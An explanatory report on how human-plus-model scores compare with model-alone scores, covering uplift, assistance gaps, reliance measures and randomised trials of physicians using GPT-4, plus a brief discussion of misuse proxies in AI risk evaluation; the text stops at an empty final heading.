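# Model-alone versus human-plus-model performance gaps

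## The three scores and the differences between them

Researchers can test a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in two ways. They can give the model a task and mark its answer, or they can have people do the task with the model's help and mark what they hand in. The same model often gets quite different scores on the same task under the two methods. Medical researchers care about the difference because doctors will be using the chatbots that hospitals buy, and a chatbot's score on an exam it took alone may be a poor guide to how well those doctors will do. People who assess the dangers of AI care about it because a model's own test scores are often all they have when they must judge how much the model would help someone cause harm.

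People using a model sometimes score lower than the model does alone, and sometimes higher. In a 2024 trial, physicians scored lower than the chatbot they were consulting. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments access to several leading models of 2025 and tested them on biology benchmarks (a benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a fixed way of scoring them). On LAB-Bench, which covers practical research skills, these participants averaged 42.2%, while models alone scored 60.5%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, participants with models reached 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. The evidence for this second result is weak, because a few participants had come across questions from the exam in full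 on the web and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports that people and a language model managed stock better together than either did without the other. Participants had the help of a standard ordering algorithm, and those who also saw the language model's recommendation averaged 0.534 on the study's performance measure. The better of the two alternatives, people without the language model or the language model without people, averaged 0.484.

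### Control, model-alone and assisted scores

Three scores are enough to describe all of these results. In an invented example, a group of novices takes a test of 100 biology questions. Novices are participants with little or no training in the field, though each study defines the term differently.

- The control score is what comparable people score without the model, usually with internet search or other ordinary resources. Say the novices get 20 questions right.
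- The model-alone score is what the model scores when researchers give it the task directly and no user intervenes. Say 60.
- The assisted score is what people score when they may use the model. Say 45.

Uplift is the assisted score minus the control score, here 45 − 20 = 25 points. The assistance gap is the model-alone score minus the assisted score, here 60 − 45 = 15 points. Both are positive, and there is no conflict in that. Someone who reports that the model helped these novices and someone who reports that the novices fell short of the model are describing the same 45 correct answers, and they differ only in what they compare them with. The two quantities also add up:

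$$\underbrace{(60 - 20)}_{\text{model-alone} - \text{control}} = \underbrace{25}_{\text{uplift}} + \underbrace{15}_{\text{assistance gap}}$$

The novices start 40 points behind the model. With its help they make up 25 of those points and leave 15 on the table.

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) collected all three scores on the same 396 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that developers commonly use to test language models. On the mathematics questions, people using OpenAI's GPT-4o scored significantly higher than people working alone but significantly lower than GPT-4o alone.

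Complementarity means that the assisted score exceeds both the control score and the model-alone score. Uplift alone is not enough, and neither is a negative assistance gap alone, as the last row of this table shows. The first row repeats the example, and the other rows vary it.

| Invented case | Control | Model-alone | Assisted | Uplift | Assistance gap | Complementarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
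| Novices gain from the model but stay below it | 20 | 60 | 45 | +25 | +15 | No |
| Novices use the model and also catch some of its errors | 20 | 60 | 66 | +46 | −6 | Yes |
| The model confuses the novices | 20 | 60 | 15 | −5 | +45 | No |
| Experts let a weaker model talk them out of right answers | 80 | 60 | 70 | −10 | −10 | No |

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) applied this strict test to AI systems that explain their suggestions. Earlier studies had found that explanations made human-AI teams more accurate, but only in settings where the AI alone outperformed the best team. In this report's terms, those studies found both uplift and a positive assistance gap.

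*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats complementarity as a yes-or-no property of a team on a given set of cases, so an assisted score of 61 would count just as much as one of 95. It also points out that a team can settle on an answer that neither the person nor the model first proposed. This is one way for a team to do better than either alone, but nobody should expect it by default. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) cites earlier work by Rastogi and colleagues on the need to name the concrete source of the advantage, such as information that the person has and the model lacks.

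The assistance gap does not show why points were lost. Users may have asked the model the wrong thing or rejected a right answer. Telling these apart takes further measures, such as relative AI reliance (RAIR), which tracks how often users switch to the model's answer when it is right, and relative self-reliance (RSR), which tracks how often they keep their own answer when the model is wrong.

### How studies estimate and report uplift

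To estimate uplift, researchers need a comparable control group. In a randomised trial, they assign people to conditions by chance, so the groups differ on average only in what the researchers gave them. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) use "human uplift study" for randomised trials, and closely related studies, that measure how access to an AI system changes human performance. They call the term a misnomer because some of these studies find no improvement.

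The same result can look larger or smaller depending on how the scores are compared. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) want every study of harmful uplift to test people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. They express uplift as the assisted score divided by the score of people alone, which is 45/20 = 2.25 in the invented example. For complementarity, which they call synergy, they divide the assisted score by the better of the other two, giving 45/60 = 0.75, and only a value above 1 counts as synergy. A ratio is easy to understand, but a small control score can make a modest gain look large. Novices who go from 1 right answer to 3 have a ratio of 3, with only two more questions right. When the control score is zero, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues interpret as a sign that the model has given people an ability they did not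 have at all.

Other studies report an odds ratio, which divides the odds of a right answer in one group by the odds in the other. The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. In the example, the odds ratio is (45/55) ÷ (20/80), or about 3.3. The same result can therefore be reported as a difference of 25 percentage points, a ratio of 2.25 or an odds ratio of about 3.3.

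Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than the controls, but that figure is an odds ratio, which readers easily mistake for a ratio of scores. Accuracy was about 5% for the controls and a little over 17% for the novices with models, a ratio of about 3.5. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 2.63 to 6.87. Researchers calculate such an interval by a method that would capture the true value 95% of the time over many repetitions of a study. This interval is wide but lies well above 1, which would mean no difference between the groups.

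### Misuse proxies

Developers' safety rules often depend on uplift. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry if it can meaningfully help novices create known threats, compared with what they could do using the tools of 2021. This threshold concerns what people can do with the model, but the tests that OpenAI committed to running before every deployment covered by the framework are automated, and OpenAI describes them as measuring proxies for the threshold. OpenAI uses slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or red-teaming (in which experts try to draw harmful output from the model), to check the automated results.

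A misuse proxy is a cheap test of this kind, such as a biology benchmark, that people use to estimate how much a model would help someone do harm. People use these proxies partly because they are fast. OpenAI says in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that its tests have to keep pace. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that a large study with human participants can take months to plan, run and analyse.

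Uplift studies are also expensive to run. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running uplift studies, and the studies they discussed had a median of 110 participants. Testing each new model requires new recruits, so an uplift study is, as one interviewee put it, "not a static benchmark that you can just re-run."

No responsible researcher will ask participants to make a weapon, so even a human trial has to use a harmless or stylised task instead. Real attackers do not sign up for studies either, so students or professionals stand in for them. A benchmark is further still from real misuse because it has no human participants. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), automated tests are broad and reproducible, but they capture little of the back-and-forth through which misuse would happen.

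Suppose an evaluator in the invented example has no trial and knows only the model-alone score of 60 and the control score of 20. The evaluator might subtract one from the other and estimate an uplift of 40 points. The true uplift is 25, so the estimate is too high by 15 points, which is exactly the assistance gap. If the novices had scored 66 with the model, the true uplift would be 46, and the same estimate would be 6 points too low. On a single task, then, the sign of the assistance gap determines whether this proxy overstates or understates uplift. Extrapolating from the harmless task to the dangerous one can add further error, which no score on the harmless task reveals.

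Evaluators usually compare the model's score with a preset threshold. If the score overstates what novices could do with the model, it causes a false alarm. Understatement is the more serious error, where the model stays below the threshold even though people using it could do what the threshold was set to detect.

The proxy's accuracy also depends on whose uplift it is meant to estimate. OpenAI sets up its tests to approximate the high end of what attackers could extract from a model, and treats the result as a lower bound because techniques keep improving. Such a score may be far too high for an average novice this year but about right for a practised user. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that studies confuse how well people use AI today with how well they would use the same model after a few more years of practice.

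Vaccaro and colleagues suggest keeping the cheap benchmark tests but correcting for their error with a statistical model, fitted to past human trials, that predicts uplift from benchmark scores. New trials would be saved for spot checks and alarming forecasts. Chang and colleagues give some reason to doubt this would work. They found that the correlation between GPT-4o's or Llama-3.1-8b's accuracy on a question and the improvement users got from the model on that question was only about 0.26, where 0 means no correlation and 1 a perfect one. This doesn't settle the matter, though, because their evidence compares questions and the proposal is about comparing models.

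### What a fair comparison requires

An assistance gap can come from how researchers ran the tests rather than from what users did. For a fair comparison, the people and the model should have the same tasks, scoring, information and tools, and comparable time. Users should also plausibly have been able to write the prompt used for the model-alone score. Few studies meet all of these conditions.

Both conditions should use the same model. OpenAI runs its automated misuse tests on a version that almost never refuses a request on safety grounds. If participants in a trial then used the public version, refusals alone could create a gap. Scoring rules can have a similar effect. On one virology task, Zhang and colleagues scored each refusal by a model working alone as zero. Models can also change during a study. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noticed that a model had started refusing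 more often, though its name had not changed.

On that same virology task, Zhang and colleagues gave participants the published paper on which the task was based, while the models working alone had to find the relevant literature themselves. This probably lowered the model-alone score and narrowed the measured gap.

Tools and time also differed. On the written benchmarks, the researchers tested models "zero-shot", with no worked examples in the prompt, while participants could ask several models follow-up questions and search the web. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The closest equivalent for a model is more computation per answer or more attempts, and a study that allows neither may underestimate what the model can do.

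The wording of the prompt can matter as much as any of these. Chang and colleagues tested each model by itself in two main ways. The first, which many public leaderboards use, required the model to reply with a single letter, with no room to write out its working. The second gave the model the question and its answer options and let it respond freely, as it would to a user. On average, the single-letter scores differed from the assisted scores by 21 percentage points, and the free-response scores by 10, so roughly half of the apparent difference came from the answer format. Even the free-response test is easier for the model than most real conversations, because it always supplies the whole question. Only 34% of the real conversations ran as the benchmark assumes, with the user passing on the question almost word for word, the model answering, and the user submitting that answer.

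Measuring uplift requires a control group whose resources the researchers have stated and can enforce. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, define uplift against public tools alone and argue that researchers must set that baseline, and the rule for what counts as a material effect, before they look at results. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) But public tools change. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, warns that search engines now have AI built in and that control participants can use a chatbot after hours. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues had their control group switch to plain web results. If AI help raised the control group in the invented example from 20 right answers to 35, measured uplift would drop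 from 25 points to 10, even though people using the same model still got 45 right.

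## How a user can end up below the model they are using

Even in a fair comparison, people using a model can do worse than the model alone. To get a good result from a capable model, the user has to supply the relevant facts, ask a usable question, get an answer, judge it and act on it. When researchers test a model alone, they supply the facts and the question themselves, and they grade the answer without anyone having to believe it or act on it.

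### Five steps from the facts to the result

Someone with a sore calf the day after a long flight most likely has a strained muscle, but long flights raise the risk of a blood clot, which needs medical care the same day.

The user may not mention the flight because they see no connection, so the model has little reason to bring up clots. A test question would include the flight, because its writer knew that it mattered. But the user can also improve accuracy at this step, because they can see that the calf is swollen and warm, and they may know things about their own case that no test question would include. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) uses the term "broken leg" for cases in which human judgment catches an algorithm's error. The psychologist Paul Meehl coined the term, using the example of a formula that predicts a man will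 go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that the man has just broken his leg will bet against the prediction.

A user who has all the facts can still ask the wrong question. For example, someone with a blood clot in their leg might assume they have strained a muscle and ask, "Which stretches help a sore calf?" A model can answer that question well while the clot goes unnoticed. However, users can ask follow-up questions, which most benchmarks don't allow.

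Even when the user asks a good question, the model may list four possible causes without ranking them, or give a different answer than it gave to the same question a day earlier. This variation can help a careful user, who may ask twice and notice that the answers conflict.

Then the user has to judge the answer, and people mostly ask about things they don't know well. They can reject a right answer (under-reliance) or accept a wrong one (over-reliance). *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) links under-reliance to people overrating their own competence. According to *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), over-reliance is often a rational trade-off, since checking takes effort and may not seem worth it. Judging is also where someone who knows the field can gain the most, by catching the model's mistakes.

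A user can believe the model's answer and still not act on it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) cites a definition of appropriate reliance that includes both the ability to tell right advice from wrong and the willingness to act on that judgment. Our traveller may believe the warning about clots but not seek care because they don't want to spend the evening in a waiting room.

Small losses add up over five steps. If each step succeeded 95% of the time, independently of the others, and a failure at any step spoiled the result, only 77% of cases would succeed.

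### What RAIR and RSR measure

Researchers can measure the last two steps together by having people answer twice, once before they see the model's answer and once after. Psychologists had long used this procedure to study how people take advice from one another. In *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?* (2022), Schemmer and colleagues used it to define two rates, relative positive AI reliance and relative positive self-reliance. They later shortened the names to relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR).

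RAIR and RSR both depend on the answer a person gives before seeing the model's. A study that only counts how often people follow right advice can't tell whether the model changed their minds or they already had the right answer. The two rates therefore cover only cases where either the person's first answer or the model's answer was right, but not both. RAIR is the share of cases in which the person switched to the model's answer when only the model was right. RSR is the share in which the person kept their first answer when only that answer was right.

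### The arithmetic of reliance

Let *a* be the share of cases where the person is wrong at first and the model is right, *b* the share where the person is right at first and the model is wrong, and *c* the share where both are right. In the remaining cases, both are wrong.

The person alone scores *c* + *b*, and the model alone scores *c* + *a*. Now the person sees the model's answer. Assume for the moment that they keep any answer on which the two agree, and that when both are wrong they don't find the right answer some other way. Then they keep all of *c*, gain the fraction RAIR of *a*, and hold on to the fraction RSR of *b*:

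$$\text{assisted score} = c + a \times \text{RAIR} + b \times \text{RSR}$$

Subtracting this from the model-alone score *c* + *a* gives

$$\text{assistance gap} = a \times (1 - \text{RAIR}) - b \times \text{RSR}$$

The first term counts the right model answers that the person rejected, and the second counts the wrong ones that the person caught. To beat the model, people have to catch more than they wrongly reject:

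$$b \times \text{RSR} > a \times (1 - \text{RAIR})$$

Full complementarity also requires users to beat their own unaided score, which they do when *a* × RAIR exceeds *b* × (1 − RSR).

In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) derive the same condition for yes-or-no decisions without asking people to answer before seeing the model's recommendation. They count how often people override the model and show that people beat it only if they override more wrong recommendations than right ones.

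In an invented example, a person is right on 70% of cases and a model on 90%. Both are right on 65% of cases, only the model on 25%, only the person on 5%, and neither on the remaining 5%.

| First answer / model's answer | Share of cases | Right at the end, both rates 0.6 | Right at the end, both rates 0.9 | Right at the end, full deference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right / right | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
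| Wrong / right (*a*) | 25% | 15% | 22.5% | 25% |
| Right / wrong (*b*) | 5% | 3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Wrong / wrong | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Assisted score** | | **83%** | **92%** | **90%** |

With both rates at 0.6, the person gains 13 points from the model but still ends up 7 points below it, because they reject its right answers on 10% of cases and catch its wrong ones on only 3%. With both rates at 0.9, they beat the model by 2 points. When the two rates are equal, the person matches the model at a rate of *a* / (*a* + *b*), which here is 25/30, or about 0.83, and that is hard to reach for someone who gets three in ten cases wrong when working alone.

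Even a user who always knew when to trust the model would miss the 5% of cases where both are wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives a more extreme example. Two people, 80% and 50% accurate on their own, use an AI system that is right only 10% of the time, and both can always tell when it is right. They score 82% and 55%. They rely on the system equally well, but their scores differ because one is more accurate than the other when the system is wrong.

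### Following the model often, and following it on the right cases

Suppose the user in the 70%/90% example can't tell right advice from wrong at all, and follows the model in a fraction *p* of the cases where only one of them is right. RAIR is then *p* and RSR is 1 − *p*, so the assisted score is

$$65 + 25p + 5(1 - p) = 70 + 20p$$

The user's accuracy rises steadily with *p*, the probability of deferring to the model, up to 90% at full deference. A user who flips a coin to decide whether to defer gets 80%. Schoeffer and colleagues prove more generally that, in yes-or-no decisions with a model that does better than chance, people who can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones will not beat it on average.

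Users can also end up below the model when they follow it about as often as it is right. Schoeffer and colleagues give the example of a model that gets seven of ten decisions right. Someone who follows it on seven of the ten could get anywhere from four to ten right, depending on which seven they choose. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) likewise distinguishes between the loss from following advice too much or too little and the loss from failing to tell the cases apart. Telling users how accurate the model is might reduce the first loss, but it does not show them which answers are wrong.

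Rejecting a model's answers too often does more to rule out complementarity than accepting them too often. If a model is 90% accurate on yes-or-no decisions, people who follow it less than 80% of the time cannot beat it, however well they choose when to override it. But people who follow it more than 90% of the time can still beat it if more than half of their overrides are correct.

In small studies, people can also beat the model by luck. In the ten-decision example, someone who randomly picks which seven answers to follow has about an 18% chance of scoring higher than the model. So when a few participants outscore the model on a few questions, it is only weak evidence that they can judge its answers.

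### What changes as the model improves

Suppose a model that scores 97% replaces the 90% model, while the person still scores 70%. Both might be right on 69% of cases, only the model on 28%, only the person on 1%, and neither on 2%. A user with both rates at 0.9 now scores 95.1%, up from 92%, but has gone from 2 points above the old model to 1.9 points below the new one.

Their judgment is as good as before, but because *b* has shrunk from 5% to 1%, even flawless checking can add only one point. Each right answer they reject lowers accuracy by as much as before, and there are slightly more right answers to reject. The break-even rate has therefore risen from 0.83 to about 0.97. An assistance gap that widens from one model to the next is not, by itself, evidence that people are getting less out of the models.

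*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a different mathematical model. In that framework, complementarity is possible only if an improving AI model becomes good enough to help the person before it becomes good enough to replace them. The more the person and the AI model overlap, the narrower the range between those two points becomes.

*b*, the share of cases that the person gets right and the model gets wrong, depends on how much their errors overlap as well as on their accuracy. With a person at 70% and a model at 90%, *b* could be anything from 0 to 10%. If it is 0, no checking can lift the pair above 90%. If it is 10%, the two never fail on the same case, and perfect judgment would give 100%. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives conditions that the correlation between human and model errors must meet before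 working together can help. On a range of real-world forecasting benchmarks, current models did not naturally meet these conditions. Prompts designed to make the models err on different cases from people had limited effect.

The calculation for the 97% model also holds the two rates fixed, but in practice they may change with the model. Campagner and colleagues examined seven clinical case studies and describe a "dominance trap", in which an algorithm's strong advantage leads people to correct fewer of its errors, which lowers RSR in the formula. When *b* is 1%, a drop in RSR from 0.9 to 0.3 lowers accuracy by only 0.6 points, which users would more than recover if their growing trust also raised RAIR from 0.9 to 0.95. But accuracy counts all errors equally, even though a missed blood clot is much worse than a needless trip to the doctor.

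### Full deference, and to which answer

A user who always hands in the model's answer has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, so the formula gives *c* + *a*, the model-alone score, and the assistance gap is zero. That score is a useful benchmark because copying takes no judgment. A group that scores well below it would have done better by copying, provided the answers its members saw were as good as those the researchers got.

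Users may often get worse answers from a model than researchers got when they tested it alone. The model-alone score reflects the researchers' prompt, which contains all the facts of the case. Suppose the model gets 90% of cases right with that prompt but only 75% with users' own questions. A user who always accepts the model's answer then scores 75%. The 15-point gap comes entirely from elicitation, since the user never rejected a right answer.

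The formula can include this loss. Let *M* be the model-alone score, *U* the share of right answers among those that users actually obtained, and *a′* and *b′* the same shares as before, but measured on the obtained answers:

$$\text{assistance gap} = \underbrace{(M - U)}_{\text{elicitation}} + \underbrace{a' \times (1 - \text{RAIR}) - b' \times \text{RSR}}_{\text{judging and acting}}$$

If the person and the obtained answers are both right on 60% of cases, *a′* is 15% and *b′* is 10%, then a user with both rates at 0.9 scores 82.5%. This is 7.5 points above the 75% accuracy of the answers they obtained and 7.5 points below the model-alone score of 90%. The user's good judgment recovers half of the 15 points lost through their questions.

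The elicitation term can also be negative, because a user who knows something the test question leaves out, or who presses the model on a doubtful point, may get better answers from the model than the researchers did.

### How well the assumptions hold

The formula assumes that people keep any answer they and the model agree on, and that they never reach the right answer when both are wrong. Campagner and colleagues call the first assumption Agreement, and in their yes-or-no setting it implies the second. They list all eight combinations of a right or wrong first answer, model answer and final answer. Agreement rules out the one where the person and the model are both right at first but the final answer is wrong, and the one where both are wrong at first but the final answer is right.

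*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) includes counts that can be used to check the formula. In the study, 46 physicians answered multiple-choice questions on dermatology, then saw a language model's answer with its cited sources and could change their own. Of 736 decisions, the physician's first answer and the model's answer were both right on 473, only the model's on 171, only the physician's on 48, and neither on 44. These shares are close to those in the 70%/90% example. The physicians dropped a right answer that the model shared only 6 times in 473, and they never reached the right answer when both had been wrong. With both rates at about 0.64, the formula predicts a score of 83.4%, and the physicians scored 82.6%.

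The assumptions work well for this kind of task because the physicians saw one fixed answer and could not ask the model anything, so there could be no elicitation loss. In an ordinary conversation, the model's answer changes with what the user types, and a user may argue the model out of a right answer. Researchers then have no single answer to sort the cases by unless they choose one, such as the first or the last.

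Asking people for a first answer may change their behaviour. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may anchor on that answer, meaning that they stick too closely to it. They reanalysed image-classification data from Tejeda and colleagues and found that people who had to answer first followed the model less, and were less accurate, than people who saw its answer from the start. RAIR measured this way may therefore be lower than in everyday use, where many chatbot users never form their own answer before they ask. In a trial with separate control and assisted groups, researchers have no first answer from the people who use the model, so they can't sort individual cases into *a* and *b*.

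The formula also fails in the other direction, when the person and the model together reach an answer that neither had alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* notes that they can average their answers when the task is to estimate a number. If one estimate is 40, the other is 60 and the true value is 50, both are wrong but their average is right. Open-ended work such as planning or writing offers many more chances for joint discovery, so the formula may understate what people with a model can do in such work.

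When a task involves physical work, a model's score on written questions can overstate how often its users succeed. A user may accept a correct laboratory protocol and then spill the sample. If users end up with the right instructions in 92% of cases and carry them out properly in 80% of those, about 74% of attempts succeed. The model's score doesn't reflect these execution errors because the model only has to answer written questions about the protocol.

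## Trials that gave physicians a chatbot

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) made the assistance gap widely known. The study took place in late 2023, when many American hospitals were starting to offer their staff chatbots. The researchers recruited 50 US physicians in general specialties, 26 fully trained and 24 residents. They randomly assigned half to use GPT-4, through OpenAI's ChatGPT Plus, alongside their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate. The other half used only their usual resources and were told not to use any language model.

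### The trial on diagnosis

Each physician had an hour for up to six written cases, or vignettes, and the median physician finished five. The cases described real patients and came from a 1994 study of diagnostic software. They had never been released publicly, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training. The researchers also used plain descriptions in place of terms that would have given away the diagnosis. For example, they described "livedo reticularis" as a purple, red, lacy rash.

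Goh and colleagues scored physicians' reasoning as well as their final diagnosis, whereas many earlier studies had scored only whether the right diagnosis appeared in the answer. For each case, physicians filled in a grid with three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, the single most likely diagnosis, and up to three next steps, such as tests. Each plausible diagnosis earned 1 point. The findings in favour of a diagnosis earned up to 2 points, as did the findings against it. The final diagnosis earned at most 2 points, about a tenth of the total. A physician who named the right disease but left the findings against all three candidates blank would lose 6 points, three times as many as for getting the final diagnosis wrong. Two physicians graded each answer without knowing which group it came from.

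The median score per case was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment for differences among physicians and cases, scores were 2 percentage points higher with GPT-4, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that this interval excludes a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 may also have helped with final diagnoses. The odds of a diagnosis that was at least partly right were 1.9 times as high with GPT-4, though the confidence interval, from 0.9 to 4.0, just includes no effect.

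The researchers then gave GPT-4 the same cases without a physician, and its median score was 92%, 18 points above the control group's. The median for physicians with access to GPT-4 was only 2 points above the control group's, which leaves an assistance gap of 16 points. Three-quarters of the answers from physicians with access scored 87% or lower, so most of these physicians would have done better by submitting answers like those the researchers got from GPT-4.

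### How firm the 92% is

The 92% comes from a secondary analysis that the researchers called exploratory. They ran the prompt three times for each of six cases, giving 18 answers, and their statistical model treated the three runs as attempts by a single participant. GPT-4 scored 16 points higher than the control group, but the estimate is imprecise because there was so little data from the model, with an interval from 2 to 30 points.

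That was also the only formal test of the model-alone score. The paper gives no interval for the comparison most people take from it, between GPT-4 alone and the physicians using GPT-4. If the model led the control group by 16 points and uplift was 2 points, it led the assisted group by about 14. Most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of model runs, so the interval should be about as wide as before, from roughly 0 to 28. These numbers are best read as an assistance gap, but the trial alone can't show whether the gap was large or trivial.

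The prompt also matters. The researchers refined theirs over several rounds, following published prompting advice, and used the same wording for every case. The physicians had no training in prompting and spent a median of under nine minutes on each case. So the 92% is a poor estimate of how well GPT-4 will perform for a busy doctor who is new to it.

GPT-4 also started from cases in which clinicians had already interviewed and examined the patient, ordered the first tests and written up the relevant findings. Goh and colleagues say that, for this reason, their results do not support letting a model diagnose patients without a physician.

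### Why the physicians gained so little

Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians may not have known how to prompt the model. The simplest version is that they left out parts of the case, while the researchers always pasted in all of it. Siden, Kerman and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots*, using the saved chat logs from this trial and its follow-up on patient management. They sorted 253 completed cases by how much of the vignette the physician had typed or pasted in. Some physicians pasted all of it, some pasted parts, some wrote a summary, and some typed short queries as if into a search engine. In interviews, one physician who pasted only parts had assumed that a full case would "overwhelm ChatGPT". Another disliked the feeling of "outsourcing all of my thinking".

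No approach did better than the others in either trial, although Siden and colleagues had expected physicians who pasted in the whole case to score higher. This is only moderate evidence against the idea that missing facts explain the gap, because physicians chose their own approach. If they tended to paste in the whole case when they were stuck, hard cases would have lowered the average score for pasting. The study also provides little evidence about other prompting skills, such as asking the model to argue against its first diagnosis, because the coders could not reliably classify physicians' instructions.

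Inexperience is a related explanation. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (BMJ, 2026) notes that many participants in studies like this one had never used advanced generative AI. In Goh and colleagues' GPT-4 group, 5 of the 25 physicians had never used a chatbot of this kind, and only 3 used one every week. Among physicians who used one more than once a month, those with access to GPT-4 scored 5 points higher than those without it. Among the rest, those with access scored 0.5 points lower. This pattern is consistent with practice helping, but the interval for the 5-point difference runs from −7 to 16, so it could easily be chance.

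The physicians may also have seen the right answer and rejected it. Kerman, Siden and colleagues (2026), in *I Double Checked It with My Own Knowledge*, interviewed 22 physicians who had just used GPT-4 on three practice cases. The physicians said they filtered its output through their own clinical knowledge and trusted it as far as that knowledge allowed. Such filtering works well against errors the physician can recognise, but badly when the model is right about something the physician doesn't know, which is when its help would be most useful. It would therefore protect RSR at the expense of RAIR.

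But nobody has shown that this happened in the trial. *Augmentation or erosion?* rightly calls all of these explanations untested hypotheses. To test this one, someone would have to count from the chat logs how often GPT-4 gave the right diagnosis to a physician who then wrote down a wrong one. Siden and colleagues had the logs but did not check whether the model's answers were accurate.

The rubric rewards complete written reasoning. A language model can fill in the whole grid in seconds, while physicians had to type their answers under a time limit. Graders did not know which answers were GPT-4's, but they may have found its fluent style persuasive. These factors probably account for part of the model's lead over the control group. They are a weaker explanation for the assistance gap, since the physicians with GPT-4 could have copied its findings into the grid.

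A trial with simpler scoring also suggests that the rubric does not fully explain the gap. McDuff and colleagues tested 20 physicians on 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, with a language model that Google had adapted for medicine. They counted only whether the right diagnosis appeared in a list of up to ten, so well-written arguments earned no points. According to a supplementary table in *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), physicians got 44.4% of cases right without the model and 51.7% with it, while the model alone got 59.1%, leaving an assistance gap of about 7 points.

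### The follow-up on patient management

The same group ran a second trial between November 2023 and April 2024, on managing patients' care rather than diagnosing them. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 2 cm lump found by chance in the upper part of a hospital patient's lung. Such a lump is quite likely to be cancer, but the right next step may be an immediate biopsy for a patient who is unlikely to come back, a scan for one who wants to avoid an invasive procedure, or repeat imaging for one who does not have long to live.

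In one trial, 92 physicians were randomly assigned to use GPT-4 plus usual resources or usual resources alone, with an hour for up to five cases. Each case was presented in stages, and physicians could not change earlier answers after seeing new information. For each case, a panel of five experts agreed on a list of reasonable answers that would earn points, and wrong answers did not lose points. The lists were long and no physician would be expected to think of everything, so a score of 40% is neither a pass nor a fail.

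This time access clearly helped. Physicians with GPT-4 averaged 43.0% and the control group 35.7%, an adjusted gain of 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2). The researchers also ran GPT-4 alone five times on each case, and it averaged 43.7%, which after adjustment was 0.9 points higher than the physicians using it (−7.2 to 9.0). The trial therefore gives no evidence of an assistance gap or of complementarity, but it could have missed a difference of several points in either direction.

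Physicians with GPT-4 spent about two minutes longer on each case than the control group, which averaged eleven and a half minutes. Goh and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have worked partly as a "time out" that made physicians stop and think about the patient. In both groups, physicians who took longer scored higher, by about 0.6 points per extra minute. At that rate, two minutes would account for just over 1 point, and uplift was still 5.4 points after the researchers adjusted for time.

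Adjusting for answer length made more difference, cutting the uplift from 6.5 points to 3.7. Longer answers earned more points, as one would expect when wrong answers lose no points. It is unclear which figure is the better estimate. The smaller one is better if GPT-4 led physicians to pad their answers. But if it reminded them of things worth doing, their answers had to get longer, and the adjustment removes some of the benefit it was supposed to measure.

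Because the scoring didn't account for errors, one researcher also rated every response for possible harm, without knowing who had written it. He judged 7.7% of responses from the GPT-4 group and 7.5% from the control group capable of severe harm. The GPT-4 group's higher scores don't seem to have come with more dangerous advice, at least in this one rater's judgment.

### Why the two results differ

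The second trial contains evidence that GPT-4 can help physicians with diagnosis as well as management. On the questions that asked for diagnostic decisions, GPT-4 raised physicians' scores by 12.1 points (3.1 to 21.0), about twice the gain on management decisions.

The two trials may reflect the same modest uplift, although only one result is statistically significant. The interval from the first trial runs up to 8 points, so it includes the 6.5 points found in the second, which had nearly twice as many physicians. If the scores are treated as comparable, the difference between the two estimates is 4.5 points, give or take about 7.

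The model's lead changed far more. GPT-4 alone scored 18 points higher than unaided physicians on diagnosis but only 8 points higher on management. The assistance gap can almost vanish when the lead is that small, even if physicians get no better at judging the model's answers. The scoring may also have helped narrow the gap. A physician who adds two sensible suggestions from a list gains points for both without giving up an answer they already believe in, whereas accepting a different final diagnosis means admitting that the first one was wrong.

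How much physicians liked or used the chatbot doesn't seem to explain the result. The physicians Siden and colleagues interviewed generally disliked GPT-4's output on management, which they found too broad, and said they relied more on their own experience. In the chat logs, physicians were also somewhat more likely to skip the chatbot on management cases. Access to the chatbot still raised scores in that trial.

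### Later trials and newer models

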